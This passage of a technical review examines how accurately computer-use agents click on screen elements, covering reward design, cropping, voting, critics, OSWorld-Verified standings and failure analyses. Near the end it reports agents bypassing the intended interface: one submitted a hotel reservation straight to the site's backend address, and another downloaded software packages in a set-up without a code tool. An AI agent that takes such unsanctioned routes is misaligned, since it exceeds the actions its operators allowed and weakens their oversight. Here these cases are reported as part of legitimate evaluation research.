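A graded reward also helps, because it distinguishes a near miss from a far one. The 2025 model GUI-G² uses a reward based on a Gaussian, or bell curve. GUI-C² combines such a curve with a bonus for hitting the box:

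R_click = 0.6 · 1[p ∈ B] + 0.4 · exp(−β(d/σ)²)

Here p is the click, B is the target's box, d is the click's distance from the target, and σ is a scale that depends on the target. The constant β controls how quickly the reward falls with distance. The term 1[p ∈ B] equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

Suppose σ is 24 pixels and β is 1. A miss at a distance of 12 pixels earns 0.4 · exp(−0.25), or about 0.31. A miss at 72 pixels earns 0.4 · exp(−9), or nearly 0. The all-or-nothing reward would give both clicks 0. With the graded reward, the near miss scores above the group's average even if no click hit, so the model can learn to aim closer.

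The drawback is that a near miss may land on the neighbouring button. A click on "Print" instead of "Export" could earn 0.31, even though it does the wrong thing. The bonus of 0.6 for a hit ensures that such a click never earns more than a click inside the box.

GUI-C² scored 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 16.1% in the same paper's test of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model of the same size. GUI-C² also crops the screen around small targets and gives harder examples more weight in training, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the graded reward.

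*UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects scores that suggest reinforcement learning in general works well. Three 7B models trained this way, SE-GUI, GUI-G² and GTA1, scored between 47.3% and 50.1%. Jedi-7B, which learned only from labelled examples, scored 39.5%. The models also differ in other ways, so the training method may not explain the gap.

Rewards are harder to define for steps of a longer task. An agent can often save a file through a menu or with a keyboard shortcut, but the recorded demonstration contains only one. A program that compares the agent's action with the recording would penalize a correct alternative. Yang and colleagues reduce the weight of such uncertain penalties and limit how far training can move the model from its starting point.

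### Pointing without writing coordinates

A model may find the right control and still write the wrong digits. *GUI-Actor* avoids the digits by adding a special token that stands for the place to click. The vision component divides the screenshot into patches, and the model compares the token's internal vector, z, with the vector z_i of each patch:

a_i = exp(z · z_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(z · z_j / √d)

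Here d is the length of the vectors. The scores a_i add up to 1, and the patches with the highest scores show where to click. During training, every patch that touches the target's box counts as correct. If the box touches four patches, the ideal score for each is 0.25.

A patch can contain parts of two buttons, and a single score for the whole patch can't distinguish them. Seg2Click therefore scores every pixel of the resized screenshot. It keeps pixels with a probability of at least 0.5, finds the largest connected region and clicks its centre.

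Two experiments compared these outputs with text coordinates on the same base model and the same training data.

| Base model | Output | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text coordinates | 87.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Patches (GUI-Actor) | 89.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Text coordinates | 88.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Patches (GUI-Actor) | 89.5% | 39.4% |
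| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Pixel mask (Seg2Click) | 89.9% | 44.3% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, patches beat text by 25 points with the older base model but lost by more than 3 points with the newer one. The 25-point lead probably exaggerates the benefit of patches, because the text baseline's accuracy on this test peaked early in training and then declined. Like the text baseline, UGround-V1-7B writes coordinates and has the same base model, yet it scored 31.1%. Newer base models may also have learned to write coordinates before this training began.

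The pixel mask's lead over text is 1.5 points, or 24 items. That could be chance, since Yuan and colleagues saw larger differences between training runs of the same model. The mask model also had three times as many trainable parameters as the text model. A reduced version of the mask model, with nearly the same number of trainable parameters as the text model, scored 42.1%, slightly below text, but it lacked some of the visual input. Another version, with about half as many trainable parameters as the full mask model, matched its score of 44.3%.

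One *GUI-Actor* experiment provides better evidence that older models could locate more targets than their coordinates suggested. It left Qwen2-VL-7B unchanged and trained only the new output component, which has about 100 million parameters. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 1.6% to 22.9%. The new component also learned something about interfaces, but it could only use what the unchanged model extracted from the screen.

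A mask can still cover too much. Wang and Huang show failures in which the mask spread across adjacent alignment buttons or colour swatches, and its centre fell outside the target. In another failure, the mask covered both a radio button and its label. The click on the label counted as a miss, although in a working program it might have selected the button.

### Looking closer

Cropping restores detail that is lost when the harness shrinks a large screenshot. The model first makes a rough guess, and the program cuts out the area around it, enlarges it and asks again. It then converts the answer back to the full screen:

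x = x_c + x̂ · (w_c / w_r)

Here x_c is the position of the crop's left edge, w_c is the crop's original width, w_r is its resized width, and x̂ is the horizontal position the model gives in the resized crop. The vertical position is calculated the same way.

Suppose the crop starts 1,600 pixels from the left of the screen and is 800 pixels wide, and the program enlarges it to a width of 1,600 pixels. If the model outputs a horizontal coordinate of 500, the click lands at 1,600 + 500 · (800/1,600) = 1,850. A 5-pixel error in the enlarged crop is 2.5 pixels on the real screen, compared with 15 in the earlier example of a shrunken screenshot.

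The crop has to be small enough to show detail and large enough to include the target and its surroundings. When Li, Meng and colleagues ran OS-Atlas-7B a second time on a crop of the screenshot, it scored 25.1% with crops 512 pixels wide and 40.2% with crops 1,024 pixels wide. The older UGround model did best with crops 768 pixels wide.

A second look can't help if the crop leaves out the target. For the instruction "delete file or folder", OS-Atlas first guessed a spot far from the delete button, and after the second look it chose a file tab in a code editor in the background. ScreenSeekeR, also developed by Li, Meng and colleagues, handles such cases by searching for the right area first:

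1. GPT-4o names areas likely to contain the target and controls likely to be near it. A "new" button, for example, often sits near "delete".
2. OS-Atlas locates these on the screen, and the program ranks the candidate areas.
3. The program crops the best candidate and repeats the search inside it.
4. Once the crop is small enough, OS-Atlas picks a target and GPT-4o checks it. If GPT-4o rejects the choice, the search continues elsewhere.

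In the example, this method found the open file window, then its toolbar, then the button. It raised OS-Atlas's score on the whole test from 18.9% to 48.1%, about 8 points more than the simple second look. Without the repeated search, the score was 41.9%, and without the neighbouring controls it was 46.4%. GPT-4o hit only 0.8% of the targets by itself, so it was evidently much better at predicting where controls belong than at clicking on them.

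UI-Zoomer uses disagreement among the first model's own guesses instead of a second model. The model predicts a box around the target eight times, with some randomness. If the boxes overlap well and the model assigns high probability to its answers, the program picks the guess that agrees best with the others. Otherwise, it discards the quarter of the guesses farthest from the middle and crops an area around the rest. The crop is at least 512 pixels wide and grows with the distance between the guesses and the size of the predicted boxes. The model then makes one final prediction from this crop.

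| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, direct | With UI-Zoomer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| GUI-G²-7B | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 59.2% | 67.8% |

Most of this gain comes from enlarging the right part of the screen. UI-Venus-7B scored 61.35% with the best fixed crop ratio, so adapting the crop's size added less than half a point, or about seven items. Tang and colleagues also tuned two of UI-Zoomer's settings for each model and test, which could account for that difference. Making more guesses was less effective. At least one of UI-Venus-7B's eight guesses was correct on 58.2% of the items, so even a perfect choice among them would have scored below UI-Zoomer.

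Cropping can reduce accuracy on easier screens. When Tang and colleagues sent nearly every ScreenSpot-v2 item to the cropping stage, accuracy fell below that of direct prediction and the test took almost twice as long. They suggest that a crop removes context the model was already using. Cropping only the uncertain items raised UI-Venus-7B's score from 94.0% to 94.9%.

Enlarging the image also doesn't help a model understand an unfamiliar symbol. With UI-Zoomer, UI-Venus-7B hit 78.1% of text targets on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 35.4% of icons. Tang and colleagues show cases in crowded layouts where the model had a clear view of several similar icons and still chose the wrong one.

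### Voting on a click

If a model's guesses scatter around the right control, their overlap may be more accurate than any one of them. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, have the model predict the target 64 times. For each pixel, they count the predictions that cover it:

v(x, y) = Σ_{k=1}^{64} 1[(x, y) ∈ R_k]

R_k is the region covered by the k-th prediction. If the model gives points instead of boxes, the program draws a square 50 pixels wide around each point. The final answer is the largest connected region with the highest count.

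On ScreenSpot-Pro, voting raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 19.8% to 24.0%. Tang and colleagues measured 27.6% for the same model without voting, so the test set-ups clearly differed. Voting added only 0.3 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 0.1 for UGround-V1-7B, and InternVL3-8B lost 0.8 points. Those three models output points, and the squares drawn around them may not match the areas the models were targeting. Voting also has little to compare when repeated answers are almost identical, as they can be. *GUI-Actor* gives the example of a coordinate model whose answer moved only from (0.898, 0.667) to (0.899, 0.666).

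Du and colleagues also used agreement as a training reward, which requires no marked targets. The reward for a prediction is the average number of votes inside its box, divided by the highest count anywhere on the screen. If the average is 12 and the highest count is 15, the reward is 0.8. After training on ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots without the correct answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, about 2 points more than with voting alone.

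Neither method checks whether the most common answer is right. If most guesses land on the same wrong button, voting selects it and the training reward reinforces the mistake. The models in the *ConClick* study often made the same wrong choices.

### Checking a click before making it

*GUI-Actor* uses a separate model to check proposed click locations. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot with a red circle at the candidate point, and judges whether the two match. It was trained on 730,000 marked screenshots, half with the circle in the wrong place. The program checks up to 20 candidates and accepts the first that scores above a threshold.

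With this check, GUI-Actor-7B improved from 40.7% to 44.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The version with the unchanged base model improved more, from 22.9% to 35.8%. The checker looks at a crop 1,000 pixels wide around each candidate, so some of the gain may come from the closer view.

Lee and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole tasks. A red X on the screen marks where the agent is about to click, and a critic identifies the control underneath, predicts what the click will do and judges whether that helps. If the critic rejects the action, the agent gets a written explanation and can revise it. During training, the researchers hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the examples so that the critic had to rely on what was on the screen. Training without the X lowered the agent's success rate from 25.3% to 20.8% on WebArenaLitev2, a set of web tasks with a limit of 15 steps.

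The critic can also keep a short summary of what the agent has done so far. Lee and colleagues tested the two functions separately on the same web tasks.

| Help for the agent | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 30.0% |
| Check of each action | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary of progress | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

The check added 7.9 points for Qwen and 5.1 for Gemini when used alone, but only 1.9 and 2.6 when the agents already had the summary. The check and the summary apparently prevent many of the same failures. Not all of these gains come from better clicks, because the critic also checks for other errors, such as typing before selecting a field or stopping too early.

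The check nearly doubled the Qwen agent's average time per step, from 8.2 to 15.2 seconds. A poor critic can also lower an agent's success rate. GUI-Critic-R1, which Lee and colleagues describe as unable to verify on-screen positions, reduced Gemini's from 30.5% to 22.1%.

### Whether better clicking finishes more tasks

The most direct test replaces the grounding model and leaves the planner unchanged. *GUI-Actor* reports one such test on 49 Windows tasks, with GPT-4o as the planner. The agent completed two tasks with the text-coordinate baseline and six with GUI-Actor-7B, a gain of 8 percentage points. The corresponding gain on ScreenSpot-Pro was 25 points.

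The sample is too small to establish the size of the effect. If the two grounding models were equally good, a gap of at least four tasks would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

The OS-MAP results described earlier provide a larger comparison, again with GPT-4o as the planner. Letting GUI-Actor-7B choose the coordinates raised the number of tasks completed from about 8 to about 47 out of 416, or from 2% to 11%. Almost all the additional tasks needed at most a simple plan.

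Both swaps started from very poor clicking, and GPT-4o was a weak planner by current standards. A better planner could benefit more from accurate clicks, because more of its failures might come from misclicks alone. But current frontier models also click far better than GPT-4o did, so further improvement would correct fewer misses.

Gains in single-click tests also may not lead to more success on whole tasks. Wang and Huang, Tang and colleagues, and Du and colleagues tested only single clicks. Yang and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, even scores for individual steps of recorded tasks poorly predicted success on live tasks, partly because the scoring rejected valid alternatives.

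## What developers report about their own models

The companies that build computer-use agents mostly publish success rates, with a few remarks on what their models do badly. Their documentation adds some detail on how they made clicks more accurate.

### The first releases

Anthropic released computer use with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude looked at a screenshot and counted how many pixels the cursor had to move to reach the right place. Anthropic called it "critical" to train the model to count pixels accurately. The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and Anthropic was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

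Claude completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model that worked from screenshots. Anthropic called it slow and "often error-prone" and said it could not yet drag or zoom. Because it saw the screen as a series of screenshots, it could also miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between them. In one recorded demonstration, Claude accidentally clicked something that stopped a long screen recording, and the footage was lost. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude was trying to click something else.

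Dragging came soon afterward. Anthropic's documentation for the version of the tool dated January 2025 lists it among the supported mouse actions.

OpenAI released its Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, the same month. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that combines GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. It worked from raw pixels, but OpenAI didn't explain how it learned to place the cursor. The agent completed 38.1% of OSWorld's tasks, up from a previous best of 22.0%.

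OpenAI also published results for a few tasks that Operator attempted repeatedly. Operator built a shopping list and a music playlist correctly in all ten attempts at each. It found a suitable concert hall in eight of ten attempts when the prompt included hints about the site's filters, and in three of ten without them. It succeeded in four of ten attempts at a task in an online HTML editor, where it had to enter a short text and format each line differently. OpenAI attributed the failures to an unfamiliar interface, which led to trial and error, and to imprecise text editing. Only the imprecise text editing could involve misplaced clicks.

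In *Failure Modes of OpenAI Operator*, an outside test from the same week, Qin (2025) described five tasks that Operator failed and concluded that it located things on the screen very well but didn't fully understand how interfaces work. Five tasks are too few to rank the causes of failure. OpenAI's agent also did poorly in the later text-selection test, so its accuracy did not extend to tasks that need finer precision.

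### Bigger images and a zoom action

Anthropic has since raised its image size limit to 3.75 million pixels for Claude Opus 4.7, about three times the limit for the 4.6 models. It recommends starting with 1920-by-1080 screenshots for Opus 4.7, which accepts them at full size. For the 4.6 models, those screenshots have to be shrunk to at most about 1,430 pixels wide.

The newer computer tool also has a zoom setting. For the smallest targets, such as checkboxes and system tray icons, Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts instead. It also advises developers to put the instruction before the screenshot in each message, so that the model already has the instruction when it processes the image.

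In internal tests, Anthropic found no consistent gain from two popular aids, cutting the screenshot into tiles and printing a coordinate grid on it. The numbered grid that helped Gemini 3.1 Pro so much worked differently, because the model picked cells instead of writing coordinates. A grid may add little for a model that already writes coordinates well.

Anthropic's comparison of its own models suggests that clicking and reasoning can improve separately. Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Opus 4.6, with fewer near misses, although Opus 4.6 reasoned better. Opus 4.7 roughly matched Sonnet 4.6's precision. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

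Anthropic gives ScreenSpot-Pro scores for two later models in its system card, or testing report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It resized each image to the largest size the model accepts and averaged the scores from five runs.

| Model | Longest side of image | No tools | With a cropping tool and Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1,568 pixels | 79.3% | 93.0% |
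| Claude Mythos 5 | 2,576 pixels | 87.3% | 90.7% |

Mythos 5 was 8 points more accurate without tools, but slightly less accurate when both models could crop the image. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the higher image limit rather than better aim.

The gain also didn't lead to more finished tasks. R&D World (2026), which collected scores from the developers' own documents, lists Mythos Preview at 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified and Mythos 5 at 85.0%. OSWorld's screens are only 1920 by 1080 pixels and the agents could zoom, so Mythos Preview's lower image limit probably had little effect on its score.

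Anthropic also changed the image dimensions it gave the model in its ScreenSpot-Pro prompts. The earlier dimensions included padding added at the bottom and right of the image. Mythos 5 was occasionally confused when it found the same image at a different size among its files, so Anthropic switched to the dimensions without padding and retested all the earlier models.

Developers increasingly avoid the problem of aiming clicks on web pages. Anthropic now offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself, much as OpenAI's browser tools do.

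More accurate clicking can't help when the target is missing from the screenshot. Some dropdown menus, for example, belong to the operating system and don't appear in a screenshot of the browser page. Anthropic notes that the model then seems to fail at the task because it can't see the menu.

### The OSWorld-Verified standings

OSWorld-Verified is Xie and colleagues' July 2025 revision of their OSWorld benchmark. They maintain an official leaderboard and usually run the agents themselves, but a trusted institution can instead send them its monitoring data and trajectories. Yutori, a company that makes web agents, published a copy of the leaderboard's data, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which shows the standings on August 7.

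The table tracks models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer whose Kimi models anyone can download. Each agent had a limit of 100 steps. None received the accessibility tree or had a separate channel for running code, so they had to work out where to click from the screenshot.

| Date on the board | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi-VL-A3B | 10.3% |
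| July 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 23.0% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | 30.5% |
| July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

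Fable 5 led the models of this kind. The best result overall was 90.2%, by Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that could also run code. Human testers completed 72.36% of the original tasks in 2024. Kimi K2.6 and several other single models have passed that level since April 2026.

OpenAI's newest models appear on the leaderboard only inside other companies' frameworks. R&D World reports a score of 78.7% for GPT-5.5, taken from OpenAI's launch materials. No Google model has its own entry among the agents that work from screenshots alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.3% inside a framework called OpenAPA, but that framework could run code, so the score is weak evidence of how well Gemini clicks.

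Anthropic's later *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) cover OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld with longer tasks. Neither has a section on OSWorld-Verified or ScreenSpot-Pro.

A success score limits how often misclicks can have ruined a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 85.1% of OSWorld's tasks in October 2024, and misclicks could have contributed to any of those failures. Fable 5 failed 14% in August 2026, so misclicks can have ruined at most about one task in seven. The score doesn't show what share of Fable 5's failures began with a misclick, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

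A high score on this board also does not guarantee accurate clicking. MiniMax M3 finished ahead of Kimi K2.6 despite its poor click score in OSWorld-Pro.

### How much the harness adds

Developers choose the harness for their own published results, and the official leaderboard shows how much such choices affect scores. The table below gives the percentage of tasks completed under different step limits.

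| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| OpenAI o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |

Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when the step limit rose from 15, the limit for OSWorld's 2024 agents, to 100. The two models from early 2025 gained less from a higher limit, and nothing beyond 50 steps.

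The results for o3 bear more directly on clicking. When Jedi-7B, a small grounding model, chose the coordinates, o3 completed more tasks in 15 steps than it did alone in 100. At the 100-step limit, Jedi-7B raised o3's score by 28 points. Neither version received the accessibility tree or could run code through a separate channel. The two harnesses may have differed in other ways, such as their prompts, but the size of the gap suggests that poor clicking was holding back a capable planner in mid-2025. o3 gained far more than GPT-4o did from GUI-Actor-7B in OS-MAP, perhaps because o3 was the better planner and could make more use of accurate clicks.

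A fault in the harness can also look like a weakness of the model. Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool that affected batched actions and raised the model's output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn. When it retested Mythos Preview, it found it had been underreporting the model's OSWorld performance. Vellum, a software company, reports that Anthropic also raised Opus 4.7's score to 82.8% after the same two changes. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, so comparing it with the older Opus 4.7 score would attribute to the new model an improvement that came from the harness. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

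Chance also affects the top scores on the board, since most entries come from a single run. H Company's Holo3, one of the few entries with two runs, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Anthropic's five-run average of 85.0% for Fable 5 therefore agrees well with the board's 86.0%.

### Microsoft's failure tables

Microsoft published more about errors in *Fara-1.5*, a family of three small web-browsing models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models receive up to three recent screenshots and a shortened web address, and they output coordinates. Microsoft trained them mainly to imitate successful runs of an agent built on GPT-5.4.

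*Fara-1.5* reports that labelled screenshots for grounding made up 8.8% of the model's training data. It also reports that seven in ten marked positions were wrong in some parts of the open dataset Jedi, so Microsoft used GPT-5.2 to remove incorrect and ambiguous examples. Training examples that stated a purpose ("increase the quantity by one") helped more on full tasks than ones that named the control ("click on plus").

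On ScreenSpot-Pro, the three models scored 55.3%, 58.0% and 58.6%. Letting them look again at a crop raised this to 59.9%, 66.2% and 66.8%.

Microsoft then had an AI judge look for every error in the models' runs on three web benchmarks, of which WebVoyager is the easiest and WebTailBench the hardest. The judge's grounding label covers only misclicks in the strict sense, with absent targets counted separately. The "selection error" label covers choosing the wrong product, place or person, replacing an unavailable item without saying so, and breaking a condition the user set. It does not cover clicking the wrong button.

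The table shows the percentage of runs with each kind of error.

| Benchmark | Model | Coordinates miss | Target not on screen | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-1.5 4B | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.8 |
| WebVoyager | Fara-1.5 9B | 23.2 | 0.2 | 24.6 |
| WebVoyager | Fara-1.5 27B | 17.5 | 0.1 | 18.3 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.4 | 17.1 | 2.5 | 14.1 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-1.5 4B | 45.4 | 0.9 | 38.7 |
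| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-1.5 9B | 46.8 | 0.1 | 35.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-1.5 27B | 31.0 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | 4.2 | 18.1 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-1.5 4B | 35.6 | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-1.5 9B | 38.1 | 0.2 | 38.3 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-1.5 27B | 31.2 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | 7.1 | 26.9 |

Microsoft doesn't say which runs these percentages are out of. They are unlikely to cover all attempts, because the 27B model completed 89.3% of WebVoyager's tasks, yet the judge found unfinished work in 62.9% of the runs counted. The percentages more likely cover only runs in which the judge found an error, and a few of those may have succeeded anyway.

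Misclicks are much more common here than in the root-cause studies, where clicking and grounding errors accounted for 7% to 13% of failures. This is probably mainly because Microsoft counts every run that contains a misclick, whatever made the run fail. Xie and colleagues counted the same way for OSWorld's 2024 figure of more than 75%. Microsoft found misclicks in 17% to 47% of the runs it analyzed, but the comparison with OSWorld is limited because Microsoft's runs were on websites rather than desktop programs and an AI judge assigned the labels. The failure analysis doesn't compare the judge's labels with human ones.

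The 27B model misclicked in fewer runs than the 9B model on all three benchmarks, and on Online-Mind2Web the percentage of runs with misclicks was a third lower. The two models had almost the same click accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. Larger models took fewer steps on average, so they may have misclicked in fewer runs because they had fewer chances to miss. Accuracy on the professional desktop software in ScreenSpot-Pro may also be a poor guide to accuracy on websites.

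Every model made other errors more often than it misclicked. The judge found unfinished work in 63% to 92% of runs. It found invented or contradicted information in 38% to 65% of runs by the three Fara models and in 22% to 29% of runs by GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.4 misclicked about as often as the 27B model and referred to absent targets more often than any Fara model.

Nearly all the selection errors were wrong values or broken conditions. In one run, the user asked the 9B model for chemistry jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, and it returned five listings, including one in Verona. Its only click in that run closed a sign-in window.

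## Whether a smaller share means better clicking

In 2024, more than 75% of OSWorld's failed runs contained an inaccurate click. In the 2026 root-cause studies, clicking and grounding errors caused 7% to 13% of failures. More accurate clicking is only one possible reason for the drop.

Suppose an agent attempts 400 tasks and fails 80, 60 of them because of a misclick. Misclicks cause 60/80, or 75%, of the failures. A better model cuts the misclick failures to 5 but still fails the other 20 tasks, so misclicks' share of failures falls to 5/25, or 20%.

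The share of failures caused by misclicks can fall to 20% without any improvement in clicking. If the original agent attempts 400 harder tasks, misclicks may still cause 60 failures, while bad plans and misread screens cause 240. The share is then 60/300, again 20%.

Multiplying the share by the failure rate tells these cases apart:

misclick failures per task = failure share × fraction of tasks failed

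The original agent's figure is 0.75 × 80/400, or 15%. It drops to 1.25% for the better model and stays at 15% for the original agent on harder tasks. But the calculation can only compare two studies if both use the same definition of a misclick failure.

### One run, several labels

An agent that has to export a report might find the "Export" button but click 10 pixels to the left of it, on blank space. When nothing happens, it might keep clicking the same spot until it runs out of steps.

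Xie and colleagues would have counted this run in their 75%, because it contains an inaccurate click. Under a root-cause rule, the label depends on whether the annotator blames the first miss, the agent's failure to notice that nothing had happened, or the exhausted step budget. In the scheme Zhang and colleagues use, these would fall under grounding (wrong coordinates), reasoning (failed self-correction), and external causes (resource limits), respectively.

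*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* classifies a repetitive run as a planning loop if the agent can't think of another strategy, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action had no effect. The audit found 20 planning loops and 36 feedback failures of this kind, compared with nine grounding errors. If all 56 had begun with a misclick, which is very unlikely, the grounding share would have been 53% instead of 7%.

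Another study of failed runs, *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), uses the opposite rule. It labels repeated clicks on the intended area as a grounding error if the screen doesn't change and the agent's reasoning shows it meant to click the right target. The label could therefore include accurate clicks on a button that doesn't respond.

Some studies have no category for misclicks. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4 into two groups. In 61.3% of the runs, the agent failed to carry out the right sequence of operations, and in 38.7% it failed to find or reach the right control. A run that failed because of a misclick would have to go into one of these groups. Zhou and colleagues warn that the two often overlap and that the percentages are only a coarse summary.

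Even under one set of rules, labellers often disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The two AI models in the audit had a kappa of 0.71 on whether a recorded failure was genuine, but only 0.41 on its cause. If they would agree on 20% of the causes by chance, a kappa of 0.41 means they agreed on about 53%.

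The AI debuggers that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the same broad category as the human annotators in 43% to 61% of runs. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the failures in four different orders, creating its own list of error types each time as it went. No two lists shared a name for an error type, although some of the ideas overlapped.

Differences of a few percentage points between studies may therefore mean nothing. The fall from 75% to 13% or less is too large for disagreement among labellers to explain, but the change in counting rule could explain much of it, as the comparison with *Fara-1.5* suggested.

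### Agents that click less

An agent that makes 20 clicks per task and misses 3% of them averages 0.6 misses per task. If it replaces half of those clicks with typed commands, it averages 0.3 misses, although its aim is no better.

OSWorld gives agents many opportunities to do this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed all 361 tasks in a recent version. One author categorised every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They estimated that about 15% require only a terminal, a window for typed commands. One such task is force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. In another 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. For example, a short script can fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the values above them. OSWorld checks only the final state of the machine, so it accepts this solution.

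Agents can sometimes write scripts even when the harness doesn't provide a tool for running code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software packages for editing spreadsheets in such a set-up. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark for scientific software, agents work from screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard, which they can also use in a terminal. A high score by an agent that works only from screenshots therefore doesn't prove that it did everything by clicking.

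Some newer agents rely heavily on commands. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), commands made up 40.7% of the agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 160 tasks intended to require both commands and the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 still earned the highest score, 0.768 out of 1, using commands for every recorded action, so it couldn't have misclicked in those runs.

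Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives examples from OSWorld 2.0 of agents bypassing the interface. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address where the site sends reservations, and submitted one directly. To combine two images, it wrote a Python script instead of using GIMP. Steelman Labs argues that models take these routes because they can't operate interfaces as well as people can. But it is developing a competing approach, and it doesn't give counts to support its claim that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks.

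If agents depended on commands to make up for poor clicking, they should do much worse without commands. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving agents the graphical interface alone and then adding a command line. Wei, Ma and colleagues (*OpenComputer*, 2026) and Zhou and colleagues compared agents using only the graphical interface with agents using only the command line. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

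| Study | Tasks | Model | Graphical interface only | Both | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 244 | GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 244 | Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7 | 59.0 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 244 | Kimi K2.5 | 53.7 | 54.5 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 244 | EvoCUA-8B | 40.6 | 43.3 | – |
| Wei and colleagues | 343 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0 | – | 67.2 |
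| Zhou and colleagues | 440 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | – | 24.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 440 | GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | – | 24.3 |

The command line helped these models only slightly on the OSWorld tasks that Shi and colleagues used. GPT-5.5 completed three more tasks with it, and Kimi K2.5 completed two more. The effect varied by program. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 83.0% to 91.5% on spreadsheets but fell from 53.8% to 42.3% in GIMP. A small model that the researchers had trained to combine the two methods improved much more, from 23.4% to 40.2%. The test left out operating-system tasks and tasks that span several programs, where commands may be more useful.

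*MCPWorld* (2025), an older comparison, also found a limited effect. Adding a command-line tool to an agent that otherwise used only the graphical interface raised its success on medium-difficulty tasks from 64% to 72%, but changed its success on easy and hard tasks by only one or two percentage points.

Wei and colleagues selected 14 programs whose tasks were suitable for the command line, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed more of the tasks through the graphical interface. The command line was faster, taking 141 seconds per task compared with 622 for the graphical interface.

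The larger gap in Zhou and colleagues' results is weaker evidence about the models, because the command-line agents could make changes only through a fixed set of commands, which could satisfy just 37.6% of the benchmark's checks. After the researchers had the missing commands added, GPT-5.5's command-line success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, higher than any agent achieved through the graphical interface. They treat the higher rate as an upper bound because they used the checks to decide which commands to add.

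Current models can therefore complete many of these tasks through the graphical interface, even if they tend to use commands when both are available. Using commands can still reduce the number of misclicks in failed runs, so the share of failures caused by misclicks is hard to interpret unless we know how often the agent clicked.

### A benchmark that changed

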